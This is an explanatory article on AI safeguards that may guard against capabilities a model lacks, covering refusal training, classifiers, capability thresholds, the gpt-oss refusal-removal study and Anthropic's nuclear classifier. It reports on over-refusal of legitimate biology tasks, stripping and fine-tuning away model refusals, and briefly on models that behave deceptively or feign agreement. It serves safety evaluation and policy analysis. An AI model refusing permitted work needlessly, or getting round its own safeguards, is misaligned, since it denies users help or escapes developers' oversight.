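# Safeguards against capabilities an AI model does not have

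## What it means to guard against a missing capability

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from helping someone cause harm. Developers of large language models train them to refuse certain requests, filter conversations, remove hazardous documents from training data, ban some uses and limit who gets access. Many researchers study whether these measures withstand deliberate attack, but it is a separate question whether the model could have given the harmful help without them. If it could not, the safeguard is vacuous, meaning that it prevents no harm, although it may still turn away people with legitimate questions.

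Apertus 1.5, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, is an example. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and modify the models, and the smaller of its two sizes has 8 billion parameters, which is few by current standards. Before release, the developers' safety team asked the models how to make weapons, assuming a moderately sophisticated attacker working at home. The team tested both the release versions and copies whose refusal behavior it had removed. According to the technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the altered copies gave realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information for household assembly or added anything to what is already on the web. When a release version refuses such a question, it is therefore withholding a recipe that would not have been enough to make the weapon at home.

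The team also saw fewer refusals in Serbian than in some of the other languages, and did not count this against release. That is consistent, because fewer refusals matter little if the answers are useless. The tests were manual and covered a limited set of cases. They left out biological and nuclear weapons as impractical for a home builder, so the result does not apply to those weapons.

### The kinds of safeguard

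Safeguards differ in what they act on. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Data filtering needs the least. The developer removes documents about, for example, biological weapons before training, or suppresses the knowledge afterwards (unlearning), which makes the model itself less capable. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and changes how the model responds to requests. A classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Restricted access prevents some people from using the model at all.

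Usage policies, which this scheme does not list, also act on people. They forbid certain uses in the terms of service and work only to the extent that users comply or the provider enforces them. Developers of open-weight models have fewer safeguards to choose from, because once they publish the weights they can no longer filter conversations or block anyone's access.

It is often hard to tell from the outside which safeguard produced a refusal. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks and found that 99.8% of the firm refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. They take this as a sign that the blocking happens somewhere in the company's access path, not in the model's weights. An auditor who attributes such a block to refusal training would be testing the wrong component.

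Of these safeguards, only data filtering changes what the model can do. The others respond to the request, the answer or the person. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' written rules, reproduces a typical rule that the assistant should not give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, including making or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rule applies equally to a model that knows the correct steps and to one that would make them up.

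### Can and will, cannot and should not

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to perform. "Willingness" is shorthand for what the model does by default, which depends on its training. Either can change without the other. Dombrowski and colleagues measured both in Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%. Compliance with openly dangerous biology requests was typically below 5% at every size, though one 70-billion-parameter model complied more often.

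They then multiplied the two numbers to estimate how much dangerous help a model would give in its released form. At 5% compliance, the product is about 0.03 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.05) and about 0.04 for the largest (0.85 × 0.05). Both estimates are close to zero because the models refuse most requests, so they barely reflect how much more the largest model knows.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into 16 categories under the two headings of its title. "Should not" refusals rest on a rule, for instance about law, privacy or dangerous information, while "cannot" refusals rest on a limit of the model, which may be unable to produce images, or lack the skill or information that the task needs. The headings can overlap, and von Recum and colleagues gave up trying to make them exclusive. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic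 image has grounds for both kinds of refusal.

Replies to weapons questions can also mix stated inability with objections to harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, asked Google's Gemma 3 about worsening nuclear fallout. The model said that the documents contained nothing on the subject, then invited other questions that did not involve harmful activities. Because a reply can contain both elements, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts stated inability and objections to harmful intent separately, and reports how often they occur together. It also describes replies in which a model says it cannot carry out an action and then indicates how someone could.

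The wording of a refusal is therefore weak evidence about a model's capability. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 prompts covering 14 kinds of harm and classified the reasons given in the refusals. About 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited inability. The models could probably have produced much of what they refused, so the 1% does not measure how often they lacked the ability. It does suggest that when a model lacks the ability, its reply will seldom mention this.

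Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and credit a safeguard when the model was only incompetent. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) re-examined 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that an automated judge had labeled non-harmful. The answers came from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model had declined because of the language or had failed to produce a usable answer.

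### Capability against safeguard

Whether a model has a capability is independent of whether a safeguard against it is in place, so there are four possible combinations, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| | Safeguard in place | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | The safeguard can prevent harm. It fails if attackers get around it, and it may block legitimate requests as well. | The model gives real help to people who intend harm. |
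| **Capability absent** | The safeguard is vacuous. Users still bear the refusals, and the developer may record as handled a risk that the model never posed. | Nothing goes wrong today. Trouble comes if testers underrated the model, or if a later version gains the capability and nobody checks. |

An ordinary user can see that a model has refused a request, but not whether it could have given a useful answer, so someone has to test the model for the capability.

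If data filtering works, the finished model lacks the capability, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that there was never anything to guard against. The right comparison is with the model as it would have been without that safeguard. For refusal training or a classifier, that is the same model with the refusals or blocking removed. For data filtering, it is a model trained on the unfiltered data, which the developer may never have built. Filtering can also leave a second safeguard, such as refusal training on the same topic, with nothing to hold back.

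### Four ways a capability can be missing

Sometimes the model lacks the knowledge. The altered copies of Apertus 1.5 gave no useful answers in the cases the safety team tried on specialized military topics, and the weapons recipes looked convincing but had gaps. Complete ignorance is probably uncommon, though. On the four-option biology test that Dombrowski and colleagues used, even the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test's questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so a middling score shows some background in the field but not an ability to build anything.

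A model may also have the knowledge but provide no uplift. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best alternative, called the baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) drew on tests of knowledge, autonomous work and refusals, and on a trial with human participants. It judged the Beam model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

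That verdict depends heavily on the baseline. Beam's developers compared it with an open model already available to anyone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects policies from twelve companies, which use other baselines. OpenAI's is the set of tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A model that only matches an open model provides no uplift by the first standard but could provide a good deal by the other two. When open models are the baseline, every capable open release lowers the measured uplift of all other models, even though the total help available to attackers has grown. A developer that uses a fixed baseline in the past may keep guarding information that is now widely available.

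Other models can give correct instructions that a person may still be unable to follow for lack of equipment, materials or manual skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that higher accuracy on its multiple-choice chemistry test does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. Similar gaps occur in computer attacks, even though these need no laboratory. An outside security firm, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, found that Apertus 1.5 was of limited use for hacking and produced output in a set format too unreliably for anyone to automate attacks with it.

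In the remaining case, the danger is real but the safeguard blocks the wrong requests, so it is misaimed rather than vacuous. The clearest examples are in biology, which includes both drug design and the study of pathogens. One task in *RefusalBench* asks for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein and a common target of cancer drugs. Matching tasks replace EGFR with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or with a bacterial toxin. Across the full set of tasks, the 19 models received identical prompts, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some caution about the toxins may be reasonable, but a shared view of the danger could not explain such a wide range. A developer can drop a vacuous safeguard without losing any protection, but needs to narrow a misaimed one.

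### Thresholds and the if-then idea

Any claim that an AI model has or lacks a capability assumes a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. The Apertus team's home attacker is an example of a threat model. Whether a capability counts as present can depend on the attacker, because advice that is useless to a trained virologist may be what a beginner lacks. The most common threat models in the policies that METR compares concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

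A capability threshold, based on a threat model, is the level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons, which requires that a model be capable of expert-level, interactive instruction that gives material uplift beyond public tools or research and enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Reciting textbook virology meets none of these conditions.

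The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out at length the rule behind such thresholds. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The capability that triggers the rule is the tripwire. In the worked example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he or she would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The rule appealed to people partly because models below the tripwire would carry no extra burden. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon and people who expected them late or never could both agree to it, since the second group would expect it to require little more than testing. In the table, a developer who follows the rule goes from "absent, no safeguard" to "present, safeguard in place" and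 avoids the other two cells.

In practice, no one can time the switch so exactly. A model that appears to lack a capability may show it under different prompting, after further training or with better tools. A poor test result is therefore weak evidence unless testers have worked at elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Even then, the usual tests only approximate the real task. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore allows for a buffer, with protections that start when tests suggest the tripwire is near. Having a buffer means deliberately accepting a vacuous safeguard for a time, and the need for one is among the main reasons for guarding early.

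METR reviewed twelve company policies in December 2025. All of them described safeguards for deployed models, nine set capability thresholds, and seven included a commitment to elicitation. The other three policies, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, described safeguards but set no capability threshold that would trigger them.

Another criticism of the rule is that developers may not follow it when a capability does arrive. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers triggers for a pause that people might have set in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or feigns agreement with its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them, but no pause followed. If that is right, a developer can fail to respond even to an obvious capability, which leads to the most dangerous case in the table, a real capability with no adequate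 safeguard.

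## Stating what a safeguard is supposed to prevent

The first task in auditing a safeguard is to write out in full the belief it rests on, as a claim that tests could show to be false. No experiment can confirm or refute the instruction "The model must not help with weapons", but experiments can test the belief behind it, which is that without the safeguard, someone would get further with the model's help and do harm.

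A complete claim has five parts: the actor who would cause the harm, the task they are attempting, the baseline they would otherwise use, how much help the model adds, and the resulting harm. If tests show that the claim is false, the safeguard is vacuous for that actor and task. It may still prevent harm by someone else, so an auditor often needs more than one claim per safeguard.

### Two thresholds and a refusal rule

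Until February 2026, Anthropic used a capability threshold called CBRN-3. In the wording that METR collected, a model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. The policy's example of such a background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. As of December 2025, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" here means compared with the tools available in 2021.

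The table sets these two thresholds beside the refusal rule from *SpecEval*.

| Part of the claim | Anthropic's CBRN-3 | OpenAI's "High" | Refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background; money and group size open | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background; money and group size open | Open: anyone who asks |
| Task | Create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | Create known biological or chemical threats | Make or deploy CBRN weapons, among other activities |
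| Baseline | Open | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Open |
| Amount of help | "Significantly", with no number | "Meaningful", and enough to enable creation | Open: "detailed, actionable" describes the answer, not its effect |
| Resulting harm | Open | "Severe", from OpenAI's general definition of "High" | Harm to people, of any size |

The refusal rule leaves the most unspecified. A usage policy clause that bans weapons development would leave the same things unspecified. A user could break that clause even if the model were no help, so a count of violations cannot show that the model has the capability.

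Small differences in wording can change the result of a test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards attached to CBRN-3, gives the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" CBRN weapons. With "or", help at one stage is enough. A model that helped people obtain materials but was useless afterwards could cross this threshold, but could stay below it if "or" were replaced with "and".

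The four kinds of weapon in "CBRN" also have little in common, and one test cannot cover them all. When Anthropic first turned on the stronger safeguards, with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the classifiers that blocked answers in real time covered only biological weapons. Anthropic says it focused its tests and safeguards on biology at first because of the potential consequences. An auditor should therefore write a separate claim for each kind of weapon.

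A written claim also lets readers identify which blocked requests are irrelevant to it. According to Anthropic, most of the ways a model could add to CBRN risk involve help with long processes over repeated conversations. The company therefore did not design its stronger safeguards to hide single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, though it notes that they often do. By Anthropic's account of the threat, blocking the formula does not serve the safeguards' purpose.

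Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. This is reasonable, but it means an outside auditor has to fill in the missing parts and say so. For CBRN-3, a completed claim for biology might read: "Two biology graduates who have never worked with viruses, given three months and a small laboratory, would complete a harmless stand-in for the hardest production step at least twice as often with the unsafeguarded model as with the internet alone. Completing the real version of that step would put a weapon capable of killing thousands within their reach." The auditor chose every number in that claim, and a critic can dispute each one separately.

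### How much help, and how much harm

"Significant" help can mean a large ratio or a large difference. Suppose one model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, and another raises it from 40% to 50%. The first doubles the chance but adds only one percentage point, while the second adds ten points but raises the chance by a quarter of its original value.

Google DeepMind's threshold, also in METR's collection, avoids the ambiguity by referring to additional expected harm at a severe scale. One simple way to calculate that quantity is:

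additional expected harm = number of attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline) × harm per success

If there are ten attempts and each success kills 10,000 people, a model that adds one percentage point to the chance of success accounts for 1,000 expected deaths (10 × 0.01 × 10,000). If there are ten attempts and each success kills 100 people, a model that adds ten points accounts for 100 expected deaths (10 × 0.10 × 100). The figures are invented, but they show why a claim without a stated harm is incomplete, since ranking the two models only by how much they help would put them in the wrong order.

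Meta's policy is more specific than most about the task. In one of its scenarios, small groups of low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols in biology, which testers could check with harmless protocols. Microsoft's policy rates a model's CBRN risk as "Low" if the model either does not respond to questions about such attacks or responds with information that is already public. A highly capable model that refused every question would meet the first condition. Its rating would then depend on the safeguard, so the rating could not be used to decide whether the safeguard was necessary.

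Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons that specifies all five parts. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programs. The task runs from designing the agent to spreading it. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The model must help enough to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and the resulting weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can test this directly, but a tester at least knows what a harmless substitute should resemble. The policy's threshold for existing kinds of weapon keeps most of the CBRN-3 wording and adds "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but still names no baseline.

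Some critics consider this kind of wording far too loose. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare developers' frameworks with established safety engineering, where a threshold is normally a number. In one such scheme, protective equipment at the lowest level may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times when it is needed, and at the highest level between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. They object that AI developers promise to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it, and they think democratic institutions, rather than developers, should set the acceptable level of risk.

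The comparison is only partly fair. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of valves, but there is no similar record of AI-assisted weapons attempts, so a failure rate would be largely guesswork. However, experiments can measure the baseline and the amount of help, and developers could specify both in advance. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, already commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk.

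### The marginal-risk checklist

The five parts describe one person's attempt and leave out how the rest of society would respond. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a broader checklist, adapted from threat modeling in computer security. They wrote it to assess the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk these add to that from closed models or older technology such as web search. It has six steps:

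1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the existing risk. Scam emails and disinformation, for example, were common before language models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds none, while one that overwhelms an existing defense adds a good deal.
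5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

To audit a safeguard, one can apply the same steps with "the model without this safeguard" in place of the open-weight model. The first step then covers the actor and the task, the second and fourth cover the baseline and the amount of help, and the third and fifth cover the defenders. A model might write excellent scam emails and still cause little extra harm if filters catch them as readily as those written by people.

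Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. In the first, attackers use a model to find software vulnerabilities automatically. Tools for this existed long before language models, and defenders use them too. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgment applies to the models available at that time and cannot be assumed to hold for current ones.

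The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open image models let people without expertise produce such images. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already documented victims. The researchers found considerable marginal risk and few good defenses. Because the models were already in circulation, the researchers saw more promise in acting against models specially adapted to make such images and against distribution of the images.

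Kapoor and colleagues also applied the checklist to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One biosecurity study, for instance, showed that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was available online. An incomplete analysis can still be correct, as they stress, but it cannot by itself show that a model adds risk. A safeguard supported only by a model's alarming output may likewise be warranted, but that output alone does not show added risk.

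The checklist's creators acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot address dangers nobody has thought of. It also identifies where developers and online platforms would need to cooperate, but does not require them to.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline can create a slippery slope in which progressively more dangerous models come to seem acceptable. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the best model already available, and developers treat one point as negligible, every model passes, and after ten releases the chance has risen by ten points. The paper therefore advises against comparing a new model with every model in circulation, since some of those already lack adequate safeguards. It still uses marginal risk, recommending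 that developers at least identify substantial increases over standard tools such as web search.

The practical remedy is to use two baselines. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve any decision that relies heavily on the first figure. Comparing a model with others currently available shows whether removing a safeguard would make a difference today. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, shows whether models as a group have become dangerous. A safeguard can be vacuous by the first comparison simply because other developers have no equivalent, in which case the better response may be for all of them to adopt one.

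### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, and with Department of Energy national laboratories. The case shows that a safeguard can have good published test results even though the claim behind it has not been publicly tested.

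NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign, to avoid handing over users' conversations. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the cycle.

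In the published test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the other 5.2% of harmful conversations were labeled benign.

We can also estimate from these figures that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the overall error rate of 3.8% equals the 5.2% miss rate multiplied by the harmful share of the test set. By contrast, Anthropic describes nuclear conversations of any kind as rare in real use.

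The difference matters most for the absence of false alarms. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of benign conversations would still have roughly a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80. Almost all conversations in real use are benign, so even a much lower error rate could produce more false alarms than correct ones.

The classifier did raise some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The announcement also reports correct detections, but the example it gives came from Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts as part of their routine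 work and did not know that the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test of detection, but it provides no evidence that anyone outside the company had tried to get help with a weapon.

None of these results shows what Claude could contribute to a nuclear weapon. The classifier labels a conversation by its subject and apparent purpose, and the correct label for a request for a bomb design is "harmful" whether or not the physics in the model's answer would be sound. The same classifier could detect these requests just as reliably if Anthropic attached it to a much weaker model.

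The claim behind the classifier has large gaps when it is written out in five parts. The task is developing a nuclear weapon, and the harm is a threat to national security. In its announcement, Anthropic refers to "bad actors" without distinguishing a lone graduate from a government program, names no baseline, and does not state how much Claude would help. One testable version would be that physics graduates without access to secret material more often produce designs that government experts judge workable when they use an unsafeguarded Claude than when they use a library and the internet. Even if a test supported that claim, the graduates would still need uranium or plutonium, which international controls on nuclear material are meant to keep from them. Those controls count as an existing defense in the marginal-risk checklist.

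### The dispute over the nuclear classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, has a background in nuclear safety. In a *WIRED* article, an extract of which the AI Now Institute published, she called the promise behind the classifier "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

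Her argument requires that Claude's training data contained no such secrets and that a model without them could give no useful help. The first premise is plausible for a commercial model, though outsiders cannot check it. The second is more doubtful, because a model might help by collecting scattered public information, explaining it or doing calculations. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources, and the government then classified his work.

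That episode weakens the second premise but does not show that the classifier is necessary. If a student could produce a design on paper without AI, the baseline is already high and a model may add little. A design on paper is also a long way from a weapon. Neither Khlaaf's argument nor the classifier's test results can establish how much further a person would get with Claude.

Khlaaf's institute, AI Now, does warn in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data could acquire nuclear capabilities, and that others might then extract the information. It cites proposals to use generative AI in licensing nuclear plants, which would need project-specific data, and OpenAI's partnership with US national laboratories. On this view, the main safeguard should be controlling what data developers receive. It also implies that a nuclear classifier could have nothing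 to prevent in one model but be useful for a later one trained on different material.

Anthropic's case for the classifier is mainly precautionary. In its announcement, Anthropic argues that developers need to watch whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable, and that a private company cannot assess this alone because so much of the relevant information is secret. It also offers the partnership as an example for other developers. These reasons could justify a classifier before anyone has demonstrated the capability, but they do not answer Khlaaf's point about the models of 2025.

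The announcement gives no result on how much Claude could help. The NNSA's year of testing may have produced one, and secrecy would be a good reason not to publish it. Anthropic's later risk reports concentrate on other dangers. The four categories in the February 2026 report and the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy include chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones. The August 2026 report also names chemical and biological weapons production as its weapons threat, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post.

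This does not show that Anthropic found no nuclear capability. The February report covers only a few risks that the company considers especially important, and a developer can leave a danger off such a list because it is unlikely, others control it, or the evidence is secret. An outside auditor can therefore confirm that the classifier detects most of the conversations it is meant to, but has no published measurement for judging whether it guards against a capability Claude actually has. To settle that, Anthropic or the NNSA would have to release at least a summary comparing what people achieve with and without Claude.

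## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

A model that scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge may be refusing to answer, or it may not know the answers. The score alone does not distinguish the two, so it cannot show whether the model's safeguards prevent anything. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, scored 0.0 on long written questions about biological threats because it refused them. The model also scored 0% at breaking into five simulated computer networks, but it never refused those tasks and failed because it could not complete them.

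To tell refusal from inability, testers give the same test to the released model and to a helpful-only version, which has no refusal training and is kept by the developer for testing. If the helpful-only version does much better, the safeguard is blocking something the model can do. If both do badly, the safeguard isn't blocking any capability that this test measures. If both do well, either the safeguard has failed or the questions are too harmless to trigger it.

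SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, asked models to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the safeguarded version of that OpenAI model refused outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. The refusal therefore blocks a capability the model has, although the evasion method the model found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

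Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version, which has its safeguards removed, fell well short of the capability needed to run a campaign on its own. The released version refused to run one, but this refusal adds no protection against a campaign the model couldn't run unaided. It may still stop the model from writing posts for a human propagandist.

### The case for publishing both results

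Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test both versions and report both results. The helpful-only result estimates what attackers could get if they broke the safeguards or stole the model. The released model's result estimates what they could get through ordinary access. Each pair of results leads to a different decision:

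- If the model has no dangerous capability and refuses reliably, the developer can probably offer it online or publish its weights.
- If it has no dangerous capability but refuses unreliably, release may still be safe. The developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model.
- If it has a dangerous capability and refuses reliably, a controlled online service may be safe. Publishing the weights is not, and the developer has to protect them from theft.
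- If it has a dangerous capability and refuses unreliably, the developer should not release it in any form until the safeguards improve.

A reader who knows only that a model refuses reliably cannot tell whether publishing its weights would be safe.

Bowen and colleagues think refusals are worth measuring even in a model with no dangerous capability, because the result is some evidence of whether the same safeguard would work in a later, more dangerous model. That is a good reason for a developer to test the safeguard internally but a weaker reason to impose it on users, although real attackers may find weaknesses that the developer's testers miss.

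In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues surveyed what companies had published and found that few reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had reported both in detail for its o1 model. Google had reported only on the released version of Gemini 1.5. Anthropic had used a "low-refusal" version but had not said how often it refused or given results for the released model. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to released versions. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice, current at the time, asked developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards.

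One objection to publishing helpful-only scores is that attackers can learn from a high score which models are worth breaking. Bowen and colleagues accept that some details should stay private. They suggest that developers at least say whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and give the full results to government bodies.

### The gpt-oss study

Because gpt-oss is open-weight, OpenAI could not rely on refusals to protect it. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion parameters.

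The team first removed the model's refusals. The altered version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. The team then gave one copy extra training in biology and another extra training in hacking. The extra training matters for open-weight models because an attacker can improve the model's abilities as well as remove its refusals.

In biology, the results depended on the kind of question. On the long written questions, which cover the stages of creating a biological threat from the first idea to release, experts scored about 20%, the released model scored zero, and the version trained for biology scored higher than the experts. An automated grader marked the answers against detailed checklists. Language models easily write long, thorough answers, so this format may make them look more capable than they are.

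A second test consists of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, meaning practical know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory and seldom write down. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but below 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

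The models did worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols with errors added, they scored below the median expert's 42%. On TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished protocols from scientists' own work, they scored below the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4%. They fell short on both tests even though the team had built extra training material specifically for this skill. Someone working alone in a laboratory would need this skill whenever an experiment failed.

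OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that, even after the extra training, gpt-oss was below the company's "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the threshold concerns help to novices. A comparison with o3, an earlier OpenAI model already rated below "High", supported the decision. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the tacit-knowledge test and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, the two scored about the same on average. The comparison depends on the earlier judgment of o3 being right, and none of the tests measured what a novice could do with the model's help.

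On this evidence, the biology refusals in gpt-oss were probably unnecessary for keeping novices from making a biological weapon, because OpenAI judged that the model's answers would not enable them to make one. The refusals did withhold some information, since the model could answer the written questions better than experts.

On most of the biology tests, at least one open model from another developer scored nearly as well as the biology version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same extra training, so the real gap was probably smaller. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They also warned, as others have, that small increases from successive releases can add up.

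### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It filtered harmful material out of the training data and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of the halving by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut this way. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology with refusals removed from both models, but the two performed about equally.

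This was not a controlled experiment, and one of the other differences between the models could have hidden an effect. Halving is also a mild measure. If hundreds of documents explain the same technique, a model can probably learn it from the half that remains. The result therefore does not show that removing every relevant document would fail. Wallace and colleagues did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had removed entirely, though they note that doing so might have made the model more capable.

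If the halving had no effect, it was an ineffective safeguard rather than a vacuous one, because it left in place knowledge that it was meant to reduce. To find out whether it had an effect, OpenAI would have to compare gpt-oss with a copy trained on the full data. o4-mini was only a rough substitute for that copy.

### When removing refusals changes nothing

Refusals were never the obstacle in the cybersecurity half of the study. The tests included capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained its hacking version of the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The extra training raised the score on the professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. No model succeeded on the simulated networks without hints.

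Most of the failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model mismanaged its time, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. If gpt-oss had refused to attack a network, the refusal would not have prevented anything these tests could detect, though OpenAI's later models are much better at hacking.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organization FAR.AI, multiply a model's accuracy by its compliance to gauge what they call its "effective dangerous capabilities". Accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test, which has nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The testers take whichever of the four answers the model rates as most probable, so a refusal cannot lower the score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the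 model agrees to answer, as judged by another model. There are 283 such requests for biology.

A direct test would involve asking the model dangerous questions and checking its replies against correct answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers, so they used the index instead.

Removing the safeguards from the Llama 3 models barely changed their accuracy in biology, but it raised their compliance rate, which had been below 5% in most cases, to as much as 95%. The table applies those two rates to the smallest model, the largest model and a hypothetical model that answers at random.

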